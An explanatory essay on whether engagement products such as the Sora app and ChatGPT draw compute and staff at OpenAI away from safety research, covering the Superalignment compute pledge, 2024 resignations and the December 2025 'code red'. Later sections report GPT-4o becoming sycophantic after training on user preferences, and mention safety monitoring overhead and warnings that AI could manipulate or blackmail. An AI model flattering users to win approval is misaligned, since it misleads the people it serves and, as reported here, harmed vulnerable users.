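# Do consumer engagement products divert frontier AI developers from work that reduces risk?

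## What it means for a product to divert resources

Since 2025, several frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of general capability, have built consumer products meant to hold people's attention. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released one in September 2025, the Sora app, which offered a scrolling feed of short videos all generated by AI. On 24 March 2026 the company announced that it would close the app, saying it wanted to narrow its focus and concentrate its staff and computing resources. *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*, published by Axios, reported that Sora had been using significant processing power while every frontier developer was short of it for both research and commercial work. Gizmodo's *Don't Get Too Attached to Any AI App* cited a Wall Street Journal report that Sora was losing $1 million a day and that OpenAI wanted the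 processors for a new model aimed at coding and business customers.

OpenAI was short of chips but used some of them to run Sora, a video app, for about six months. Critics say that such products take computing power, researchers and executives' attention away from work that makes AI safer. Defenders answer that the products pay for that work, or that the resources would otherwise have gone to another commercial use. Sora's closure doesn't settle the argument, because OpenAI evidently decided that the chips had a better use, but according to the Journal that use was another product.

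### Compute, engagement and risk

Compute is the processing capacity of AI chips. People measure it in chips, chip-hours or money. Because chips differ in power, researchers often convert a mix of chips into the equivalent number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Developers use compute in two main ways. Training produces a model by adjusting its internal numbers using a vast quantity of data. Inference means running the trained model to answer users. Every ChatGPT reply uses inference compute, as did every Sora clip. Research compute is all compute not used to serve users, namely training runs and the experiments around them.

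An engagement product is one that a company judges mainly by how often and how long people use it. A video feed clearly fits that description. ChatGPT fits it in part, since some people pay for it to get work done and most pay nothing. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) put paying customers at about 100 million, or 8.5% of weekly users.

Risk-reducing work means research and capabilities that lower the chance of serious harm from AI. It includes alignment (getting models to do what their developers and users intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), monitoring models in use, and defensive work in computer security and biology. Some of this work happens outside departments with "safety" in their names, which makes it hard to count.

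In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name "differential technological development" to the case for putting such work first. He doubted that anyone could permanently stop a technology that many parties had reasons to pursue, but he thought people had more influence over how fast technologies arrive and in what order. He therefore proposed slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up the beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the hazards of other technologies. With nanotechnology, for instance, he wanted defences in place before offensive capabilities reached many independent powers. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he restated the idea as a general principle and applied it to AI, hoping people would learn to control very capable systems before building them.

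On Bostrom's view, what matters is how fast safety research advances relative to capabilities research. A company that slows both by the same proportion loses some safety research but doesn't obviously make the world more dangerous. Critics of engagement products therefore need to consider how much the products slow capabilities research as well as safety research.

### The four links

A product diverts a developer from reducing risk only if four conditions hold. The product must use a scarce resource, and the developer must be able to move that resource to another use. Without the product, at least part of the resource would have gone to work meant to reduce risk, and that work would have succeeded in reducing it. If any of these conditions is false, the claim of diversion is false, even if the product was wasteful.

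Scarcity is the easiest to establish, at least for chips. Axios described the industry-wide shortage, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in the prospectus it published before selling shares to the public that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Researchers and executives' time are scarce too, but no company publishes accounts of either.

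It is much harder to show where the resource would have gone otherwise, because that depends on what the company would have done without the product. A frontier developer could give an idle chip to safety researchers, but it could also use the chip to train its next model, serve paying customers whose usage it already rations, or run another experimental app.

Even compute that reaches safety researchers may do less good than its quantity suggests. A team may be short of ideas or people rather than chips. Some alignment work also makes models more useful and so easier to sell, which can bring forward the deployment of the systems it was supposed to make safer. Safety compute may still be valuable, but these are both reasons not to measure risk by counting chips.

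### A simple model

Suppose that a product occupies P chips and brings in enough revenue to pay for gP chips. Without the product, the developer would have P chips free for everything else. With it, everything else gets gP. The difference is (g − 1)P. If the developer gives a fraction s of any additional compute to risk-reducing work (call this its safety share), the product changes safety compute by

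s(g − 1)P

Suppose a product uses 2,000 chips at a developer whose safety share is 2%, a round number chosen for illustration. If the product earns nothing, g is 0 and safety work loses 40 chips. If it earns exactly what its chips cost, g is 1 and nothing changes. If g is 1.5, the revenue pays for 3,000 chips, so the developer has 1,000 more than it would without the product, and safety work gains 20.

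In this model, the critic and the defender disagree about g. The safety share affects only how much is at stake, so if the share is small, the stakes are small in either direction. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's fleet at the equivalent of about 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later. Two thousand chips would have been about 0.5% of the 2024 fleet and 0.1% of the 2025 fleet.

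The 40 chips are also a small part of the 2,000 that a product with no revenue uses. Without the product, the other 1,960 would go to purposes unrelated to safety, such as training a more capable model or serving business customers. If faster general progress raises risk, those chips matter too. Suppose each chip given to safety work lowers risk by v, and each chip given to other work raises it by an average of c. Freeing all 2,000 chips then lowers risk on balance only if 40v is greater than 1,960c, which means v must be more than 49 times c. If v is less than that, the video feed reduces risk on balance by keeping chips away from work on stronger models.

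Few critics or defenders would be comfortable with that conclusion, and there are ways to dispute it. Much ordinary commercial inference may be close to harmless, in which case c is near zero and the answer depends on the 40 chips. Some general capabilities also help people who defend computer networks or develop vaccines. But anyone who counts only the 40 chips leaves out the other 1,960, which are most of what the product displaced.

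The formula holds only if the developer has a single pool of interchangeable chips and s stays constant. In real companies, s can easily vary. For example, managers might have given safety work 2% of the freed chips, but give it only 1% of the chips bought with consumer revenue because the consumer division keeps a claim on its own earnings. At g = 1.5, safety work would then gain 30 chips and lose 40, so a profitable product would still leave it with 10 fewer. If a developer instead sets a fixed safety budget each year, s for an extra chip is zero until the next budget, and no product changes safety compute before then.

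Timing also matters, because a product uses chips now, while its revenue buys chips that arrive later. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and, when demand exceeds that capacity, uses short-term rentals that typically cost more per unit. Someone who thinks the next year or two will be decisive for AI safety should therefore give less weight to a defence based on future income. A product can attract investment as well as revenue, and g should count both. Disney, for example, agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI as part of a deal over Sora, though Axios reported that no money changed hands.

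### How OpenAI divides its compute

No public document gives P or g for any one OpenAI product. The company-wide totals are better known, and they show how much compute goes to serving users.

The usual baseline for 2024 comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. It estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on inference, so a little under three-quarters went to research. Epoch worked from press reports of documents that OpenAI had shared with investors in September 2024. Those reports gave $3 billion for training, and $1 billion for research whose cost OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years" in its books. Epoch assumed two years, so it doubled the research figure to get the amount incurred in 2024. It then added this to the training figure because nobody outside OpenAI knew how the company separated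 training from research. The documents relied on projections for the last quarter. The inference figure also presumably leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

Epoch AI judged from reported figures that OpenAI's 2025 compute spending was split roughly evenly between research and serving users. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion for that year, which would mean about $8 billion for each. Sacra, an investor-research firm, puts inference at $8.4 billion but doesn't name its source. On these figures, serving users went from about a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending to about half in a single year. Products crowded out research as a share of that spending, but the amount spent on research compute still grew by roughly 60%. The critic has to argue that it would have grown faster without the products,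 which can't be inferred from these totals.

OpenAI hasn't published a prospectus, where one would expect to find audited figures. Fortune (2026) reported that it filed confidentially for a share sale in June 2026, so the regulator can read the draft but the public can't. PYMNTS reported in November that the company now aims to list in 2027. The nearest substitute is the journalist Ed Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, which gives figures from leaked audited accounts that the Financial Times had independently verified. They put research and development at $7.81 billion in 2024 and $19.18 billion in 2025. Cost of revenue, the direct cost of providing what customers buy, was put at $2.65 billion in 2024 and $7.5 billion in 2025.

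These lines are not an audited split of compute. Jacobs, in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, interprets the rise in cost of revenue as probably inference and the research line as largely training. That is reasonable, but a research budget also pays salaries. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, its largest cloud supplier, come closer to showing how compute was split. Zitron lists $10.59 billion of the 2025 payments under research and development and $6.05 billion under cost of revenue, a ratio of about 64 to 36.

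That doesn't match Epoch's even split. With smaller items added, the payments to Microsoft also total $17.2 billion, more than the $16.3 billion reported for OpenAI's entire cloud bill. Some of the money may have paid for things other than compute. Some of the cost of serving free users may also be counted under sales and marketing, where Microsoft charged another $527 million. Research probably took between half and two-thirds of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025, and the sources don't support a more exact estimate.

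The leaked accounts allow a crude estimate of g for the company as a whole. OpenAI took in $13.07 billion in 2025 against a cost of revenue of $7.5 billion, or $1.74 for each dollar spent on serving customers. If the $5.73 billion it spent on sales and marketing is subtracted from revenue, the ratio falls to 0.98. The same calculations for 2024 give 1.40 and 0.98. OpenAI's products therefore earned more than enough to cover their own chips, but only roughly broke even after sales and marketing. Both ratios are rough, since cost of revenue includes more than chips and some marketing pays off in later years. They are also averages across products, so a coding tool that businesses pay for could have a ratio far above 1 while a free video feed has one close to 0.

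OpenAI's total compute spending for 2026 is clearer than how it is divided between research and serving users. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute that year, roughly triple the year before. Sacra cites a projection of $14.1 billion for inference. If both figures held, serving users would take less than a third of the total and the balance would have shifted back towards research, but the figures come from different sources and may not count the same things. Longer-term forecasts also show a smaller share going to serving users. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, citing The Information's account of internal documents, reported that OpenAI expected to spend $665 billion on training and running models through 2030. According to The Decoder, nearly $440 billion of that, or about two-thirds, is for training. These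 are OpenAI's own projections, and it had just revised them sharply. When OpenAI briefed investors on its third quarter in November 2026, press reports such as Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* gave revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion, but not how compute was divided.

### How far chips can switch

The model's single pool of chips is a fair approximation for much of what a frontier developer rents, because training and inference run on the same kinds of hardware. In its prospectus, quoted by Tom's Hardware, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", even though its chips come from four different designers. SpaceX, which owns the frontier developer xAI, says in its own prospectus that it can use its clusters for its own AI, including training Grok 5, while renting out part of the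 capacity (reproduced in Willison, 2026). Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for a share. If a company can rent part of a training cluster to a competitor within weeks, it should be possible to move chips between two of its own departments.

There are limits to moving chips from serving a product to training a model, and the most obvious is the size of a training run. Training a large model requires many chips in constant communication, usually in one place, whereas a model that answers users can run as separate copies on small groups of chips. Epoch AI assumed that GPT-4.5, a large OpenAI model of early 2025, took between 40,000 and 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. A run of that size could not be done with 2,000 chips scattered across the data centres that had been serving a video app.

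Epoch AI estimates that only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, basic research, generating synthetic data and similar jobs, many of which need far fewer chips at a time. Most safety research also needs fewer chips at a time. Testing a model for dangerous behaviour or monitoring it in use mostly involves running the model, which is inference. Chips freed from a consumer product may therefore suit safety researchers better than they suit the team training the next flagship model.

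Epoch AI also points out that a developer may be unable to reassign some machines to research, because cloud companies operate them and use them to sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The compute that Microsoft used in this way for OpenAI's models may have equalled up to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. Closing a product that runs on those machines would free chips for Microsoft. Sora was OpenAI's own app, and the Journal reported that OpenAI reclaimed the processors, so this limit probably mattered little for Sora.

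How much compute a product diverts also depends on the time of day. People use consumer products unevenly, and a developer needs enough chips for the busiest period. Gizmodo noted that Anthropic began limiting how much its customers could use Claude at peak hours. Outside those hours, some of the capacity is free for research that can wait, so a product with a peak demand of 2,000 chips may take considerably less than 2,000 chips around the clock from other teams. The P in the formula should therefore be the number of chip-hours that the product kept other teams from using. No developer has published that number for any product.

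## OpenAI's 2023 promise of computing power for alignment research

More than two years before it released the Sora app, OpenAI publicly promised a specific amount of compute for work that reduces risk. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), published on 5 July, announced a new research team to find ways of controlling superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team, which aimed to solve the main technical problems within four years. OpenAI wrote that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

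OpenAI's existing alignment methods depended on people supervising the model, and Sutskever and Leike expected this to fail once a model was much smarter than its supervisors. They wanted to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human, then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work. As part of this, they planned to have AI models help people evaluate difficult tasks, to automate the search for bad behaviour, and to train some models to be misaligned on purpose to check that their methods caught them. Leike seemed pleased with OpenAI's offer, and AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quoted his tweet that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

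### What "secured to date" meant

The 20% applied only to the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If that was 100,000 chips, the promise would cover 20,000. If OpenAI's fleet then doubled every year, those 20,000 chips would be 10% of the fleet after one year, 5% after two and 2.5% after three.

OpenAI's real fleet has at times grown much faster than that. Epoch AI's estimates imply that it more than quadrupled during 2025, so a fixed block of chips that made up 10% of the fleet at the start of the year would have made up about 2.3% by the end.

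It was also unclear how OpenAI would spread the 20% over four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported in Fortune that the company never gave the team a clear way to calculate it, according to one person familiar with the team's work. That person said the promise could have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% in each. It could even have meant 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. With 100,000 chips at the start and a fleet that doubles every year, the three readings give very different amounts:

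| Reading of the promise | Chips in the first year | Chips in the fourth year | Share of an 800,000-chip fleet in the fourth year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20,000 | 20,000 | 2.5% |
| 5% every year | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.6% |
| 1% for three years, then the rest | 1,000 | 17,000 | 2.1% |

"Secured" is also ambiguous, because it could include capacity that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, which would make the starting number larger. But on any of these readings, alignment researchers had no claim on compute that OpenAI secured after July 2023. In the earlier model's terms, the promise implied a safety share of zero for additional chips, however many OpenAI later bought with revenue from consumer products.

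OpenAI pledged the 20% to the problem of aligning superintelligence, not to the Superalignment team alone. It called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected many other teams to contribute. It also said the new team's work would come on top of its existing efforts to make products such as ChatGPT safe. An outsider checking whether OpenAI had kept its promise would therefore have needed to know what every team was using its chips for.

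### The resignations of May 2024

Sutskever left OpenAI in mid-May 2024, and Leike announced his resignation on Friday 17 May. Explaining his reasons on X, Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months, that it had sometimes struggled for compute, and that its research was getting harder to do.

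Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, replied on X. They thanked Leike and agreed that the company needed to keep improving its safety work as its models became more powerful. They wanted rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop, which Kahn took to mean more testing of models in development and less theoretical work on controlling future ones. In the passages he quoted, they didn't respond to the complaint about compute. OpenAI didn't answer his request for comment.

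By then OpenAI had told the roughly 25 remaining members of Superalignment that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. On the day Leike resigned, Goldman (2024), also writing for Fortune, relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI would fold the team into its broader research.

The more detailed claims about compute come from unnamed sources. About six people familiar with the team told Kahn that OpenAI had never given it anything close to 20% of the compute secured by July 2023. They said the team got much less, through the company's ordinary compute budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers who needed more between budget meetings could ask for what OpenAI called "flex" compute, but the sources said executives routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology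 officer, was involved in the decisions. Neither responded to Kahn. The team did publish research in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said a lack of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas.

The six sources disagreed about when the team's shortage of compute started. One said the team had been short from the beginning. The other five said the problem got worse after November 2023, when the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI fired Altman. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the firing but said he regretted it after the staff rebelled. Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board and never went back to work, although he didn't formally leave the company until May. On their account, the team lost the one person with enough influence to get it chips.

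Kahn's sources had been close to the team and may have shared its grievances. They had reasons to stay anonymous, because some feared losing their jobs and others their shares in the company. OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back the vested shares of former employees who criticised it. Altman said that he hadn't known about the provision, that OpenAI had never tried to enforce it, and that the company was changing its paperwork. All of Kahn's sources agreed that the allocation had been far below 20%.

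In April 2026, Tech Brew summarised a New Yorker investigation that put the team's share of computing power at around 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. It isn't clear whether that is a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 or of the larger amount it had later. The same percentage of the larger amount would be somewhat closer to what OpenAI had promised.

An allocation of 1% to 2% would break the promise on the first two readings in the table, but it is consistent with the early years of the third. In May 2024, OpenAI could have argued that it still had three years to provide the rest, though closing the team would have weakened that argument. It could more plausibly have argued that other teams' alignment work counted towards the 20%. OpenAI has not published the figures needed to check this.

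### Alignment work after Superalignment

Holmes's *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* reports that OpenAI explained the change as a move of alignment researchers into its main research arm. There is a reasonable case for this, since researchers who work beside the people training the main models may hear about problems sooner and may not have to ask for chips separately. But the arrangement makes their compute harder to count and leaves no single leader responsible for defending that compute. Holmes thought critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority.

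Staff continued to leave, and in August 2024 Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* reported that nearly half of those working on the safety of AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as a person) had gone. Some left for reasons other than computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left by May, told Vox that he had lost trust in the company's leaders and their ability to handle AGI responsibly.

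At the end of 2024, OpenAI told Rosie Campbell that it would dissolve her team, AGI Readiness, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. She testified about this in May 2026 as a witness for Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI for allegedly abandoning its charitable mission. According to Piedmont Exedra, she said that the company had become less focused on research and more focused on commercial products during her time there. According to the same report, she learned at the end of 2024 that Superalignment would close too, but press accounts had already reported its closure in May 2024. The earlier accounts are probably right, since reporters wrote them as the team was closing.

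On cross-examination, a lawyer asked Campbell about the massive amounts of compute that AI development requires. She agreed that OpenAI needed it for commercial products but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". If she is right, the defence that products pay for safety work is much weaker. However, her answer conflicts with Superalignment's plan, which depended on a great deal of compute. The jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*.

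OpenAI's public statements in 2026 about its safety staff are hard to reconcile. According to Tech Brew, when the New Yorker asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." But in September, OpenAI published a procedure for handling unauthorised behaviour by its models. Varghese reported in *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* that the company's safety and alignment teams would investigate such cases. OpenAI evidently still employs people to work on alignment, but these reports don't show how much computing power they have.

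In August 2026 OpenAI gave another 20% figure for safety, but it measured something different from the 2023 promise. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported that a new system for monitoring the company's riskiest work increased the compute needed for that work by about a fifth. Monitoring therefore makes up about a sixth of the combined total. OpenAI said it wouldn't charge customers for the monitoring. If the system covered a tenth of OpenAI's compute, it would add about 2% to the company's total use. The system needs this extra compute for as long as it runs, and uses it to watch models rather than to research how to align them. Unlike the 2023 promise, the amount grows with the amount of work covered.

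OpenAI's other safety commitments that autumn were mostly about access and disclosure. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that in November OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations assess its models and safeguards. It offered them resources including model checkpoints (saved versions of a model), source code and training data, but did not mention a quantity of compute. The headlines on OpenAI's *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November cover subjects such as detecting misalignment and a tool for stopping AI workloads, but none announces a share of compute for alignment research.

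The four-year deadline that OpenAI set itself in 2023 falls in July 2027. Ten months before that deadline, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail* quoted the passage. His statement isn't enough to blame the missing computing power, because he was describing every developer and OpenAI had warned from the start that the team might fail.

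### Which products Leike could have meant

Leike named no product in the posts that Kahn quoted. He can't have been complaining about the Sora app's feed, because he resigned 16 months before OpenAI released the app. OpenAI had shown its first Sora video model in February 2024, and work on it may have competed with his team for research chips, but the public couldn't yet use the model when he resigned.

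ChatGPT is the more obvious candidate. OpenAI had demonstrated GPT-4o, a new ChatGPT model with speech features, days before Leike resigned. Fortune (2024) reported that month that many of OpenAI's new employees came from product, sales and marketing, whereas earlier ones had tended to come from AI research or safety. Because ChatGPT is partly an engagement product, Leike's complaint may well have been about engagement in a broad sense.

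Even so, he didn't say that the chips his team lacked had gone to serving ChatGPT's users. Epoch AI estimates that serving users took only about a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, so Superalignment was also competing with other researchers for chips. One new line of research had become much more promising around the time Superalignment was announced. In *An Alien Mind*, the essay that Mint quoted, Pachocki (2026) recalled that in mid-2023 a project called RLSlow gave OpenAI its first confidence that it could scale up the training of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Pachocki didn't say that the project took chips from alignment, but work of this kind could have used them even if OpenAI had launched no new consumer products.

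Alignment researchers at OpenAI were short of compute before the company had an AI video feed, so the feed can't be the only reason for their shortages. It could still have made a later shortage worse. But if OpenAI handled spare chips in 2025 as Kahn's sources said it did in 2024, any chips it saved by not building Sora would have gone to executives who had repeatedly refused an alignment team's requests, despite the company's public promise.

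## OpenAI's Applications division and the "code red" of December 2025

A year after OpenAI closed its Superalignment team, Altman announced that Fidji Simo would become chief executive of Applications, a division that brought together the company's existing business and operational teams. In the same message to staff, published on 7 May 2025, he said he would increase his own focus on research, compute and safety (OpenAI, 2025).

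Simo was then running Instacart, a grocery-delivery company, and had sat on OpenAI's board for a year. She had earlier spent ten years at Facebook, where, according to Mint's *Who is Fidji Simo?*, she was vice-president for video, games and monetisation and later ran the Facebook app. Altman presented her appointment as a division of labour, but it could easily look like a decision to turn a research lab into a social media company, because few executives have more experience of products that depend on people's attention.

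### What Simo took over and what Altman kept

Altman wrote that OpenAI had started as a research lab and had since also become a product company and an infrastructure company, each big enough to stand alone. Simo would lead the "traditional" company functions, while Research, Compute and Safety Systems would continue to report directly to Altman. Republic World's *'I Wish I Had Listened'* names three senior people who reported to Simo: chief operating officer Brad Lightcap, chief financial officer Sarah Friar and chief product officer Kevin Weil.

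Simo therefore ran the products, while Altman kept Compute and would still have to settle any dispute between ChatGPT and the researchers over computing power. In principle, this protected researchers better than giving the products division its own chips would have. But it also meant that appointing Simo couldn't relieve Altman of the decisions that matter most for diversion.

Simo started work in August 2025, the month before OpenAI released the Sora app, so the app was presumably well under way when she arrived. According to *Fidji Simo’s medical leave from OpenAI puts a spotlight* (Hinchliffe, 2026), published in Fortune, OpenAI had "essentially split its organization in two" by April 2026, with Simo overseeing much of the core business while Altman concentrated on research and compute. By then, Simo had overseen the introduction of ads in ChatGPT, the launch of ChatGPT Health and the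 purchase of TBPN, a technology talk show.

OpenAI also hired other managers who had worked at Meta. Gary Briggs, once Meta's chief marketing officer, became OpenAI's interim head of marketing in April 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons*. Ashley Alexander, a former vice-president of Instagram, worked on health products before becoming head of the consumer product unit, The Indian Express' *OpenAI looks to bring ChatGPT, Codex under one product team* reported in May 2026. Chloé Bakalar, previously Meta's chief ethicist, joined in August 2025 to lead work on AI ethics rather than products and left within a year, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*.

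A few names can't show how far OpenAI's staff as a whole shifted towards consumer products. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) reported that OpenAI had 3,200 employees in December 2025. The same month, the episode notes for Core Memory's podcast *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025) described its research arm as a 500-person lab. If both figures are right, about one employee in six worked in research. The rest weren't all in Applications, since some build data centres, for example. Neither source gives figures for an earlier year, so the share in research could have been rising or falling.

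### The code red

On 1 December 2025, Altman sent staff a memo declaring a "code red" over ChatGPT. He called for a "surge" to improve the chatbot and told staff to delay other work, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025).

Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’* explained that OpenAI's alarm scale runs from yellow through orange to red. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said in an interview for Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company declared a code red when it wanted a "focusing effort on one particular topic". It had declared earlier ones in response to the Chinese developer DeepSeek and to Anthropic's Claude, according to Kahn and colleagues. OpenAI told them that the December code red would last eight weeks, longer than usual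 because of the holidays.

The immediate cause of the code red was competition from Google, whose Gemini 3 model, released in November, had beaten OpenAI's best on several tests. Kahn and colleagues reported that the Gemini app had 650 million monthly users, up from 450 million in July. ChatGPT was still well ahead, with more than 800 million weekly users, but visits to its website fell to 5.84 billion in November, the second monthly fall of the year, while visits to Gemini's rose by 14% to 1.35 billion. OpenAI was also losing business customers to Anthropic, according to a survey by Menlo Ventures, though OpenAI disputed the figures and pointed out that Menlo had invested in Anthropic.

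Press accounts mostly agree about what Altman delayed. Search Engine Land listed advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse. SiliconANGLE (2025) added that Altman meant to postpone these projects rather than scrap them. Kahn and colleagues wrote that the delay affected agents less than it affected advertising and shopping.

About a week after the memo, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that Altman wanted the company to pause side projects such as its Sora video generator for eight weeks. Within days OpenAI announced a deal with Disney, which was to supply characters for OpenAI's products, so the pause can't have been a general retreat from Sora. The app also stayed open until the following spring. Pausing development frees engineers and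 the chips they use for experiments, but not the chips that generate clips for users. If the pause lasted the planned eight weeks, it covered about a third of the time between the app's release and the announcement of its closure.

By early April 2026, the delayed projects had fared very differently:

| Altman's order in December 2025 | What had happened by early April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Delay advertising | OpenAI had introduced ads in ChatGPT |
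| Delay agents for health | OpenAI had launched ChatGPT Health, a related product |
| Delay agents for shopping | OpenAI had scaled back Instant Checkout, a related shopping feature |
| Pause work on Sora | OpenAI had announced that it would close Sora |

For eight weeks, OpenAI put ChatGPT's popularity ahead of income it had been counting on from advertising and shopping. That was a reasonable investment if losing users to Google would have cost more later. But the resources OpenAI moved to ChatGPT that winter could fund research, including safety research, only after the users they attracted or kept had brought in revenue.

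OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.2, in mid-December and an image generator on 16 December. Simo told reporters that GPT-5.2 had been in development for months and that the code red hadn't determined its timing, although the extra resources had helped. Altman planned to end the code red after another release in January, with better images, more speed and a better personality. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced when the code red ended. Consumer popularity didn't remain the top priority for long. By March, executives were shifting the company towards coding tools and business customers, according to Calcalist's *Code red*, which relayed another Journal report.

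### Training ChatGPT on what users prefer

Altman's top priority for improving ChatGPT was "better use of user signals". He also wrote that OpenAI should top rankings such as LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. These details come from the full Journal article, which the blogger Low (2025) reproduced in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*.

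OpenAI collects the same kind of judgement from its own users. According to the Journal, ChatGPT showed people pairs of answers millions of times a day, and engineers trained new versions of the model to produce the sort of answer people chose. Staff called the method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization", and tracked how often a model won these comparisons. They used it heavily on GPT-4o, which became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024. Early versions of GPT-4o with a lot of this training did little better than before on internal tests of science and reasoning, but far better than OpenAI expected on LM Arena.

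GPT-4o also raised the number of people using ChatGPT each day, which employees could track on internal dashboards. One person who worked on the model called the increase a "wow" bump. The accounts include no numerical target for daily users during the code red, and LM Arena is the only measure Altman named in the passages the Journal quoted. But the same training had improved both measures, so anyone who used that training to raise a model's LM Arena ranking would expect more daily users too.

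The method had already caused trouble, because people comparing two answers can prefer the one that flatters them, and a model that learns from their choices can become sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear. Some staff had warned that relying too much on user signals could make the model unsafe. By the spring of 2025, some people had become delusional or manic while using GPT-4o for long periods, and families later sued OpenAI, alleging that it had put engagement before safety. OpenAI and some experts say it's unclear how far chatbots cause such episodes, because the people affected might have become ill anyway.

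OpenAI declared a code orange over sycophancy that spring and gave the problem more resources. It later adjusted its training to give user feedback less weight, and said that changes to GPT-5 had led to 65% fewer responses that fell short of its mental health guidelines. According to the Journal, Altman believed by December that the company had dealt with the worst effects and could now benefit from the method. A spokeswoman said OpenAI balanced user feedback with expert review and extensive testing.

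An engagement product can therefore increase risk without taking any computing power from safety researchers, because the developer may train the model to hold people's attention. It can also create work for safety staff. A count of OpenAI's safety employees would include the people repairing GPT-4o, although a model trained less to hold attention would have needed less repair. If those people would otherwise have studied how to control more capable systems, the product diverted them even though they stayed on a safety team.

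User signals mattered more in 2025 because smarter models no longer attracted users as reliably. The Information reported in *How OpenAI's Organizational Problems Hurt ChatGPT* that usage had surged after each big upgrade in earlier years. In 2025, several employees said, most users didn't seem to care that the model had become more intelligent. Researchers and product managers could want the same work done as long as better reasoning also brought in users, but they had more reason to compete for chips once it no longer did.

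### The researchers who left

That competition became public at the start of 2026, when the Financial Times interviewed ten current and former employees. They said OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the large language models behind ChatGPT, and that senior staff had left as a result. The Irish Times reprinted the article as *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026).

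The best known was Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research who left in January after almost seven years. He had run the team behind OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*. Tworek said he wanted to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI". His interests included continual learning, which would let a model keep learning from new data without forgetting what it had already learned. People close to him told the Financial Times that OpenAI's leaders had rejected his requests for more computing power and staff, and that this ended in a stand-off with Pachocki, the chief scientist.

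Others described a more general shortage. Researchers had to ask senior executives for computing "credits", and several people said those who didn't work on language models often received none, or too few to test their ideas. A former senior employee said that working outside the main projects felt like being "a second-class citizen".

Chen, the chief research officer, rejected this. He said long-term, foundational research "continues to account for the majority of our compute and investment", with hundreds of projects proposed by researchers themselves. Pachocki has also said that OpenAI sets aside compute for long-term work, according to the blogger Chiang's notes on an interview with him.

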